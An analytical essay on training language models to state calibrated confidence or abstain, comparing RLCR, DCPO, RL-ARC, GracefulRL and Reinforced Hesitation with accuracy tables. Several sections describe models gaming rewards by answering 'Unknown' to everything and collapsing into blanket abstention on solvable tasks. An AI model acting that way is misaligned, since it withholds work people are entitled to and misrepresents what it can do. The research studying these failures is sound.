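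### A safe reward that still lowered accuracy

The Brier-log hybrid meets all three conditions, so a model maximizes it by answering as well as possible and stating its true chance of being right. Training with it reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy little or not at all on BigMath and HotpotQA. But on DeepMath the model got only 26% right, compared with 42% after training for correctness and 41% with k = 1.

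Its calibration was good, with an ECE of 0.03, and its Brier score of 0.19 was better than the 0.22 for k = 1. The Brier score was better because it got more questions wrong, and outcomes are easier to predict at 26% accuracy than at close to 50%.

The appendices suggest that the model learned more slowly with the hybrid. Before reinforcement learning, it got 16% of the DeepMath problems right and stated 93% confidence on average. The penalty for a wrong answer at 93% confidence was 0.86 with k = 1 but 1.73 with the hybrid, so the hybrid pushed the model much harder towards low-confidence answers. Those answers were also wrong more often, which left fewer right answers for the model to learn from.

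Getting more questions right is still the best policy under the hybrid, but the incentive to improve is weak once confidence has fallen. At a stated confidence of 16%, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one under the ordinary reward for correctness, 0.32 more with k = 1, and only 0.17 more with the hybrid. If this weak incentive caused the loss of accuracy, longer training might reverse it, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

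They also suspect that abstention contributed to the accuracy loss, since on HotpotQA the rewards with the heaviest penalties for overconfidence tended to produce more abstention. They did not count abstentions for Qwen2.5-3B, so this is unconfirmed. Qwen3-4B, trained with the hybrid reward, abstained on less than 1% of the DeepMath problems and got 74% right. That would suggest the loss depends on the model, but formatting errors made the comparison with other rewards unreliable. After training for correctness only, more than half of Qwen3-4B's outputs were invalid, and its accuracy was 45%.

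The 26% accuracy figure seems to come from a single training run, and these runs can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. When the researchers trained two Llama models on BigMath, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed with every reward they tried, safe or unsafe. A proof that a reward is safe rules out only one cause of lower accuracy, the incentive to answer wrongly at the optimum, and does not guarantee that training will reach that optimum.

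### "Unknown" and giving up the task

People sometimes close the gap between their performance and a standard by giving up the task, as Kluger and DeNisi describe. A model in training can similarly close the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by responding "Unknown" with 0% confidence instead of trying to answer. Neither becomes more skilled by doing this, and both are more likely to do it when the task is hard.

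The causes are different, though. A student who drops a course may be discouraged, think that more effort won't help, or want to protect their self-esteem. The experimental results can be explained without attributing any of this to a model. "Unknown" became more common because it received a higher reward than a guess, and the developer can calculate in advance where that will happen. A student who quits also usually forgoes the grade, whereas a model that gives up on every question gets a perfect score if the Brier score is the only reward. Encouragement might bring the student back, but for the model the developer has to change the reward, for example by lowering k from 2 to 1.

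## Adding a calibration term to reasoning training

A reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty, gives a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. But a model trained this way may still reason less well than one trained only to be right, and experimental results are mixed. Damani and colleagues, who call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), report almost no loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues report a clear loss on hard mathematics and argue that accuracy and calibration pull training in opposite directions and need separate rewards.

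### The original experiments

In RLCR, the model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with that answer, and states a confidence from 0 to 1. The algorithm applies a single reward to the whole response, so the reward for the confidence also makes the model more or less likely to produce similar reasoning.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, using RLCR, which adds a calibration term to the correctness reward. On 1,000 test questions with both relevant sources included, the model's accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after training for correctness only. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. On six datasets it was not trained on, the RLCR model was more accurate (56.2% against 53.9%), but its ECE was still 0.21. For OLMo-2 and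 Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA accuracy was also less than a percentage point lower with RLCR than with correctness-only training.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. The RLCR model's ECE rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, and asking the ordinarily trained model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The researchers also sampled several answers to each question and took a vote. Weighting each vote by the answer's stated confidence picked the right answer more often than a simple majority did.

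A single calibration score can be misleading. The ordinarily trained model stated between 85% and 100% confidence on nearly everything. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, because all the methods got about 90% right there. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff similarly worried that the confidence of the people they trained may simply have matched the difficulty of the test.

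RLCR also worked on mathematics, where accuracy was 72.7% compared with 72.9% for ordinary training. The variant with brief fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty did nearly as well on mathematics (72.2%) but got only 43.8% right on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a habit the model picked up while training on mathematics, and at most a small part came from lost skill, which the researchers had first suspected.

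### Losses on hard problems

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five problem sets. MATH-500 is the easiest for this model. The problems in AMC and the harder AIME come from American school competitions. They also tested CCGSPG, another group's method, which changes the GRPO objective based on the model's token probabilities, without asking it to state its confidence.

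| Accuracy, in % | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AMC 2024 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, not asked for a confidence | 90.4 | 76.1 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 29.2 | 60.4 | 0.248 |
| GRPO, asked for a confidence | 88.0 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 40.0 | 28.3 | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 90.2 | 75.0 | 60.5 | 32.8 | 24.1 | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| CCGSPG | 88.6 | 71.1 | 62.3 | 38.3 | 27.5 | 57.6 | 0.230 |

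On AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8%, while GRPO scored 40.0% when asked to state its confidence. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the researchers ran it four times, so the gap is about nine answers out of 120. On MATH-500, RLCR was no less accurate than GRPO. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found a gap of one problem on AIME 2024 (12 right instead of 13) and none on AIME 2025.

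The loss also appeared in other tests, which makes it more convincing. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GRPO raised accuracy from 22.8% to 32.0%, but RLCR raised it only to 26.7%. On HumanEval+, where the model already got 90% right, RLCR was only 1.3 points behind GRPO. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model at mathematics, did lose accuracy on MATH-500, scoring 28.8% after RLCR and 36.3% after GRPO. RLCR seems to fall furthest behind GRPO where the model is weak.

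### What it costs to ask for a confidence

Just asking the GRPO model to state its confidence lowered its average accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%, and asking the original model lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 46.4%. The request could affect the answer because it was in the prompt, before the model started to reason. People may also answer differently when they have to rate their confidence, though researchers suspected that this made them think harder.

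This changes how much of the loss to attribute to RLCR. On average, RLCR is 3.9 points behind GRPO without the request, but only 0.9 points behind GRPO with the same request. In that second comparison, RLCR is ahead on MATH-500 and both AMC tests, and the whole deficit comes from the AIME.

Neither comparison is quite fair. Ma and colleagues trained GRPO without asking for a confidence and added the request only in the test, whereas RLCR's training included it throughout. The missing control is a model that states a confidence during training but gets no reward for it. The researchers' own method is the closest substitute. It also asks for a confidence during training, and it averaged 60.8%. A model can evidently get used to the request, so the request alone probably doesn't explain why RLCR scored more than 4 points lower. It can't explain CCGSPG's lower accuracy either, because that method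 doesn't ask for a confidence.

Damani and colleagues avoided the problem for the ordinarily trained model by asking for its confidence only after it had answered. When they gave it the full RLCR prompt instead, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on HotpotQA and 1.3 points on the unfamiliar tasks. Asking for confidence before the model answered lowered accuracy in both studies, but by much less in theirs.

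### The gradient-conflict proof

Ma and colleagues offer a proof, based on gradients, that the conflict between accuracy and calibration is fundamental. The gradient of a quantity, such as accuracy, is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises it fastest. Two gradients conflict when a small step along one worsens the quantity that the other would improve.

The proof assumes that the model is overconfident and that it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right answers more likely, which raises average confidence. But an overconfident model needs lower average confidence to be calibrated, so the accuracy and calibration gradients point in opposing directions.

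The argument does not account for the rise in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60% of answers right, stating 90% confidence in its right answers and 80% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high. If accuracy rises to 70% and the model keeps stating the same numbers, average confidence rises to 87%, but calibration improves because the gap shrinks to 17 points.

In the appendix, the calibration loss depends on both average confidence and accuracy, so its gradient should have a term for each. The proof omits the term for accuracy. This omission reverses the result if the loss depends only on the size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy. When accuracy rises by one point, average confidence rises by one point times the difference between the confidence of right and wrong answers. That difference can't exceed 1, because confidence runs from 0 to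 1. The gap therefore shrinks or stays the same, and improving accuracy does not conflict with improving calibration.

RLCR applies its Brier penalty to each answer separately rather than to the average gap. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 1.8 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 in ordinary training, so the penalty strengthens a very overconfident model's incentive to be right. Below 50% confidence, the penalty weakens that incentive, and at 10% the difference is only 0.2. The tension between calibration and accuracy therefore appears on hard questions, once the model has learned to doubt its answers, whereas the proof assumes it appears while the model is overconfident.

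### The best end state and the path of training

Damani and colleagues proved a theorem about the best end state, which doesn't establish how quickly training gets there, or whether it does. Ma and colleagues measured models after roughly 120 training steps, so the theorem and the experimental results can both be right.

One way RLCR can slow or divert training is that the stated confidence affects the reward for the reasoning. Suppose every answer in a group is right, but the model states 100% confidence on some and 50% on others. The 100% answers earn 1 and the 50% answers earn 0.75, so training makes the reasoning behind the 50% answers less likely, even though it was just as successful. On a hard question, a wrong answer at 10% confidence earns 0.24 more than a wrong answer at 50%, while a right answer at 10% earns only 0.20 more than a wrong one at 10%. As a result, much of the training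 signal for the reasoning comes from differences in confidence.

The other explanation is that RLCR rewards improvement unevenly. For a calibrated model, raising the chance of being right from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds 0.03. In ordinary training, both add 0.10. If a model can't improve on everything at once, RLCR favours progress on questions the model already mostly gets right. None of these studies tests this explanation, but it fits the losses on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

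Slow learning can't be the full explanation, because accuracy sometimes falls during training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on mathematics with RLCR as a comparison for their own method. The 4B model's accuracy on AIME problems peaked near step 400 and then declined, while its Brier score generally kept improving. The researchers used reward on MATH-500 to choose which saved version of each model to test, and they chose step 800 for the 4B model. A developer who tracked accuracy on hard problems separately might have stopped earlier.

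They also found that one model used only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. This must have been the 1.7B model, since they say the 4B model didn't have this problem. The training problems were hard for the 1.7B model and it may rarely have been right, so the low values aren't necessarily blanket hedging. But confidence this low leaves little incentive to improve. Among other RLCR models, those of Damani and colleagues used the full range of confidence on HotpotQA, while those of Ma and colleagues moved to the extremes.

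### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), the remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, keeps the confidence reward away from the reasoning. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes eight responses to a question. Each has its reasoning and answer first, then a marker, then a confidence from 0 to 1.
2. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
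3. Each confidence gets a target halfway between the group's accuracy and the outcome of that one answer. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The reward is minus the distance between the stated confidence and the target.
4. The algorithm compares the eight answer rewards with each other, and separately the eight confidence rewards.
5. A mask then applies the answer rewards only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence rewards only to the confidence tokens.

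A correct solution therefore still earns the full reward for solving the problem, even if its confidence is badly chosen. DCPO had an ECE of 0.128 and averaged 60.8% on the five tests, about the same average as GRPO without a confidence request. The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version of DCPO | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Without separate training of reasoning and confidence | 57.3% | 0.258 |
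| Without group accuracy in the target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Without single outcomes in the target | 60.5% | 0.209 |

Separation seems to be worth 3.5 points of accuracy. One reason for caution is that accuracy also fell by 2.1 points in the row without group accuracy, where the mask is still in place and only the confidence target has changed. The reasoning tokens there get the same kind of reward as before, so either the confidence training affected the reasoning through shared weights, or two runs of the same method can differ by about that much. The version without separation also had a much higher ECE than RLCR (0.139), which doesn't use separation either. DCPO's confidence target may work badly in a combined reward, so this comparison can't show how much RLCR would gain from separation.

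DCPO also departs from the theory behind it, because the proof that it leads to calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, and distance from a target is not one. In the example with six right answers out of eight, suppose the model can't tell which two are wrong. It gets the highest reward by stating 87.5% every time, because that is the target for most of the answers, even though only 75% of the answers are right. Using group accuracy alone as the target would remove this incentive, but that version was worse calibrated on the AIME, perhaps because those problems were harder than the ones in training.

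Training confidence after correctness also seems to work less well than training them together. Damani and colleagues applied the Brier score to the analysis and confidence of a model they had already trained for correctness. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the model's ECE of 0.08 and AUROC of 0.53 were worse than RLCR's. They suggest that the finished model may have been a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other. The second idea is almost the opposite of a gradient conflict. DCPO is compatible with both ideas because it trains the two together but keeps their rewards separate.

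### A second confidence, for the reasoning

Lee and Lee keep the combined reward but ask the model for two confidences, one in the answer and one in the reasoning that led to it. Their method, RL-ARC, adds two penalties to RLCR to discourage high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, it loses 0.15 times the square of its confidence in the reasoning.

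They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and six other sets of questions. The Llama model had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The table gives accuracy, with ECE in brackets.

| | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% (0.40) | 54.8% (0.22) | 56.5% (0.18) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tasks | 47.6% (0.50) | 46.0% (0.20) | 47.3% (0.16) |
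| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% (0.32) | 66.0% (0.16) | 66.1% (0.15) |
| Qwen3-8B, other tasks | 47.2% (0.48) | 51.0% (0.22) | 51.6% (0.17) |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% (0.35) | 52.1% (0.29) | 56.7% (0.25) |
| Llama-8B, other tasks | 40.5% (0.53) | 42.1% (0.28) | 43.3% (0.19) |

RLCR was less accurate than ordinary training on mathematics with all three models, by 0.6 to 7.4 points. About two thirds of the largest loss comes from AMC 2023, a test of only 40 problems, on which the Llama model scored 45% with RLCR and 70% with ordinary training. That result also fits poorly with the idea that RLCR does the most harm where a model is weak. On the other tasks, RLCR was more accurate with two of the three models.

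RL-ARC did better than RLCR in every row, though some of the differences are too small to rely on. When Lee and Lee varied the weights of the two penalties for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on mathematics ranged from 54.1% to 57.6% without a clear pattern, a spread about twice the 1.7-point difference between RL-ARC and RLCR. The improvement in calibration on the other tasks is more consistent and came mainly from the penalty on wrong answers, which by itself lowered ECE for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.20 to 0.15. The penalty on right answers by itself did not improve ECE but was accompanied by slightly higher accuracy.

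The added penalties also make the reward slightly improper. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 57% confidence in its answer and 46% in its reasoning. This pushes the model slightly towards underconfidence, which helps only where it is still overconfident.

### Comparing the results with findings on people

In Stone and Opel's experiment, feedback on calibration did not help students tell one artistic period from another, and art lessons did not improve their calibration. RLCR appears to be an exception, since a single reward improved both ECE and AUROC on HotpotQA. But the students' feedback was a graph summarizing 100 judgements, while the Brier penalty applies to every answer, so the model scores better if it states lower confidence on the answers that tend to be wrong.

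The model may also have had less to learn from RLCR than novices had to learn about paintings. The token probabilities of the ordinarily trained model already separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for the RLCR model's stated confidence. During RLCR, the model may mainly have learned to report information it already had, while the novices had no such knowledge to begin with.

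Where models lack that information, they behave more like the students. After training on mathematics with either RLCR or RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of only 0.54 on other tasks, even though both methods had cut ECE by more than half. Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the RL-ARC model's stated confidences among the questions, which destroys any link between a confidence and its answer. ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 on mathematics and from 0.16 to 0.19 on the other tasks, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 after ordinary training. They correctly conclude that RL-ARC did more than spread out the confidence values, but nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training survived the shuffling, so most of this model's gain in ECE was blanket hedging.

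Research on people also suggests that single noisy outcomes mislead them, because they change a good rule after each miss. Ma and colleagues make a similar argument for including group accuracy in DCPO's target. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, a single outcome, scored 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, while the accuracy of eight answers has a standard deviation of 16.

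The evidence for this in models is mixed. RLCR learns only from single outcomes and still reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, probably because each update averages over many answers. Removing single outcomes from DCPO's target hurt calibration more than removing group accuracy did. The two worked best together on the AIME. On the 2025 problems, AUROC was 0.84 with group accuracy alone, 0.72 with single outcomes alone and 0.95 with both. These figures are rough because there are so few problems.

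Group accuracy reflects how hard a question is for the model, and the single outcome shows whether this particular answer was right. The experiments on people had no equivalent of group accuracy, since people usually remember their answer when asked the same question again.

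## Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know"

Some developers skip stated confidence and directly reward a model for abstaining when it is unlikely to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests, like the usual training reward, give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know.

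Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests. Under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user scores lower than a fair one with some factual errors, so even there "I don't know" may score worse than an invented answer.

Their remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

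p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. Answering then earns 0.2 on average when the chance of being right is 80% and loses 0.2 when it is 70%.

A follow-up in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, points out that a reward of t for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive as an error penalty. An error penalty of 1 is equivalent to an abstention reward of 0.5, a penalty of 4 to a reward of 0.8, and a penalty of 10 to a reward of about 0.91.

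### How often leading models abstain

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The *Nature* paper repeats the comparison, then tells the models that only right answers count and that they should guess if unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
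| gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, *Nature* | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, *Nature* | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but not when both models are told to guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. If the instruction left its other answers unchanged, only about 9% of the answers it had been withholding were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction. GPT-5-mini was mostly abstaining on questions it would have gotten wrong, though it also withheld some right answers.

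In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also ran four larger models, all released in 2025, with and without a simple check. The model answers each question twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The printed scores imply these results, to within about a point:

| | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
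| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions, and the other models abstained on fewer than a tenth. The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it improved every model's score under a scoring rule that subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a right answer.

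Stating the penalty in the question made the models abstain more, but not enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

### How a model learns to abstain from everything

Training can also overcorrect. Arora and colleagues propose a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, where c is between 0 and 1. The fallback can be saying "I don't know", or an agent might undo its changes to a database or hand the task to another model. Falling back is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below c.

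Suppose a model early in training succeeds in 20% of its attempts and cannot yet predict which ones will succeed. With c = 0.4, an attempt earns 0.2 on average and abstaining earns 0.4. The model's average reward is highest when it always abstains, so training makes abstention more likely on every question.

That is the right policy for a model that will always succeed 20% of the time, but not for one that could reach 60% with practice, because abstaining ends the practice. While the model attempts 90% of the questions, raising its success rate by 10 points adds 0.09 to its average reward. Once it attempts only 1% of them, the same improvement adds 0.001. If it then writes 32 responses to a question, there is a 72% chance that all of them are abstentions. These all get the same reward, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The chance that at least one response succeeds is about 6%.

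Arora and colleagues prove a general version of this. As one outcome becomes almost certain, the gradient of the average reward shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the other outcomes. This is harmless when the almost certain outcome is success. The proof covers the average update and ignores sampling noise. It explains why a collapsed model doesn't recover, but the collapse begins because 0.4 is more than 0.2.

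The demonstration used a small neural network in solvable mazes on a 15-by-15 grid. The network could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or take an always-clear passage to a safe square as a fallback. Hitting a wall or running out of time was an error. The researchers trained the network with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other attempts in its group.

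| Reward for the safe square (c) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The network stopped using the safe square and made many errors |
| 0.2, close to its initial success rate | It kept some success but soon stopped improving, and mostly chose the safe square |
| 0.3 or more | It always went to the safe square and never reached the goal |

The researchers tested GRPO at c = 0.4, and it also collapsed. Adding a bonus for varied behaviour, a common remedy when a model settles on one action too early, did not help. Most runs still ended at the safe square, and RLOO with the largest bonus ended up producing only errors.

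Language models did the same. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics using RLOO with c = 0.4, ended up abstaining on every training problem. In Minesweeper, where a model uncovers squares on a grid while avoiding hidden mines, the researchers counted leaving a board unfinished without hitting a mine as the fallback. Qwen3-4B, trained with RLOO and c = 0.5, never hit a mine or finished a board.

### An objective that keeps the model trying

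Their method, GracefulRL, keeps the order of the three outcomes but replaces the average reward. For each question it maximizes

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error).

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so always abstaining is one of the worst things the model can do. In practice, the successful responses in a group share a weight of 1 − c, and the responses that are not errors share a weight of c. If only one of 32 responses succeeds, it therefore gets the whole 1 − c, which 16 successes would have to split.

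This objective encourages slightly different behaviour from the original reward. When a model's success rate on a question, s, is below c, the objective is highest if the model attempts the question a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − s) of the time. With c = 0.4 and s = 0.2, the model should attempt it 75% of the time, which gives an average reward of 0.25, compared with 0.4 for always abstaining. In effect, the model makes some avoidable errors under GracefulRL so that it keeps practising. Once s reaches c, the model should always attempt the question, as under the original reward.

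If no response in a group succeeds, the first term drops out and the second favours abstaining. This helps with hopeless questions, but it also means small groups can still cause a collapse. In the mazes with c = 0.8, groups of 16 or 32 attempts ended at the safe square every time, while groups of 64 still succeeded sometimes.

On the mathematics problems where RLOO had made Qwen3-1.7B abstain every time, GracefulRL reached 21% success and 58% abstention by the end of training. Under the original reward, this scores 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.44, only slightly more than the 0.40 for always abstaining. But unlike a model that always abstains, this one solves some problems and can keep improving.

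The researchers trained the larger Qwen3-4B at five values of c, each with its own instruction. The instruction for c = 0 was always to attempt an answer, and the one for c = 0.8 was to be "quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, switching from the first instruction to the second cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 points. Since the success rate was at most 20.9% with the first instruction, the model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems with the second. The effect extended to unanswerable questions in fields such as history and medicine, where the model abstained more appropriately with the careful instruction than with a more optimistic one.

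In Minesweeper, rewarding the model for falling back even raised its success rate. The researchers trained it on boards that take 8 turns to solve and tested it on 500 boards that take 12.

| | Success | Error | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| RLOO, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

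The model trained with c = 0 hit most of its mines late in the game. By then it had little chance of finishing, and a safe move earned nothing, so it lost nothing by gambling. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe leads the model to boards that are easier to finish. The 10-point gain is too large to come from the choice of 500 boards, but success was slightly lower at c = 0.25 than at c = 0, so part of the pattern may come from differences between training runs.

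A simpler fix led to too little abstaining instead of too much. The researchers kept the reward for abstaining below the model's current success rate and adjusted it as the model improved. Qwen3-4B at first abstained on about 30% of its training responses, then abruptly stopped around step 850. By the end, it almost never abstained and was wrong about 57% of the time.

### Reinforced Hesitation and TruthRL

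A three-level reward doesn't always need a special objective. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) propose Reinforced Hesitation, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. The confidence threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ), the same as in the instructions Kalai and colleagues proposed, but Reinforced Hesitation applies the penalty during training.

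They argue that instructions alone are too weak. They told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points, in tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong on more than 10% of the questions. The models in the *Nature* paper did respond to stated penalties, perhaps because SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, where ignorance may be easier to detect than a slip in a calculation.

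Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which the model has to work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it was wrong about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and errors fell to a few percent at most.

With a penalty of 10, the model came close to abstaining on everything. Around step 80 of training, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to about 10%, but it still abstained on more than 95% of the harder ones. Answering earns more than abstaining at this penalty only if the model is right more than 91% of the time, and it was probably that accurate on the few easy puzzles it still attempted. In the mazes, the remaining attempts earned less than the safe square, so the rewards did not push the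 network to attempt more.

The model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle and earned 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 earned 0.56 per puzzle when the researchers graded it with a penalty of 20, so abstaining on every puzzle was a failure of training rather than a sensible response to a high penalty.

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model from 2026, on harder competition mathematics:

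| Penalty for an error | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 93% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

This model started from a much stronger position than the maze network. It could solve most of the problems, so attempting them usually earned a reward, and it could partly predict which ones it would get wrong.

A single model trained to follow whatever penalty the prompt states varied its abstention rate by only 8 points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 points for models trained separately at each penalty. GracefulRL's single model responded much more strongly to its instructions. This could be because it used a different objective or because its instructions described the desired caution in words instead of as a penalty, but no experiment has tested the two explanations separately.

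Wei and colleagues' TruthRL uses a fixed three-level reward. Mohamadi and colleagues describe it as close to their own method with a penalty of 1, which encourages answering above 50% confidence. Arora and colleagues list TruthRL among methods whose type of training can be brittle, but they tested GRPO and RLOO with their own rewards, not TruthRL itself. Results with Reinforced Hesitation show that this kind of reward can work when the model is already good enough at the task.

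### Quitting early in learning

The collapse resembles a beginner quitting chess after losing their first ten games. The losses accurately reflect a beginner's skill, but by quitting, the player never finds out how good they could have become. The maze network was in the same position, since the reward for the safe square was higher than the network's success rate at the start, though perhaps lower than the rate it could have reached.

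Discouraging feedback lowered people's performance on average in Kluger and DeNisi's review, but the average doesn't show how many people quit or how early. People who have quit may start again after watching others succeed, or after a teacher tells them that most beginners lose. A model that learns only from its own attempts can't recover in these ways once it stops trying, so the developer has to supply examples of success, lower the reward for abstaining, or restart training. It is easier to prevent this by training for success first and rewarding abstention only once the model succeeds often enough.

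### When lower accuracy is worth it

OpenAI considers errors worse than abstentions, so it counts a model as improved if it gives slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. The lower accuracy is then an intended tradeoff of the training. The opposing argument, reflected in WildBench's grading, is that a model exists to answer questions, and even a flawed answer can help someone who would get nothing from "I don't know".

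Which view is right in a particular case depends largely on how much harm an error does. If a right answer is worth 1 and an abstention 0, losing some right answers to avoid some errors is worthwhile when the harm from each error is greater than the number of right answers lost divided by the number of errors avoided.

| Change | Right answers lost, per 100 questions | Errors avoided, per 100 questions | Worth it if an error costs more than |
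|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini instead of o4-mini, SimpleQA | 2 | 49 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 with the consistency check, SimpleQA | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B told to be careful, AIME | 3.1 | 70.2 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, penalty of 1 instead of 0 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, penalty of 10 instead of 0 | 26 | 8.7 | 3.0 |

The first four changes are worthwhile if an error does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The last is worthwhile only if the harm is more than three times the good. An error in a medical dose may be that harmful, but an error in a suggestion that the user can test in seconds probably isn't. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a made-up meaning for an acronym, which does much less harm than a false claim about how many people a lift can carry.

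Abstaining also does less harm when the missing answers can be recovered, for example by passing the question to another model or a person. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess recovered 5.8 points of accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues recovered more by repeating a question whenever the model abstained. With up to 64 tries, the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% right to 92.5%, though its errors also rose. The model trained without a penalty got 84% right. The researchers also passed each mathematics problem from the most cautious model to less cautious ones until one answered. When they left out the model trained without a penalty, this method got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong, using about 1.5 queries per problem.

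A collapsed model has no such answers in reserve, and its policy can score poorly even under the reward it was trained on. In Minesweeper with c = 0.5, always falling back gets a reward of 0.5, while the GracefulRL model got 0.774 + 0.5 × 0.166 = 0.86. Even a developer willing to trade accuracy for fewer errors therefore has good reason to reject the collapsed model.

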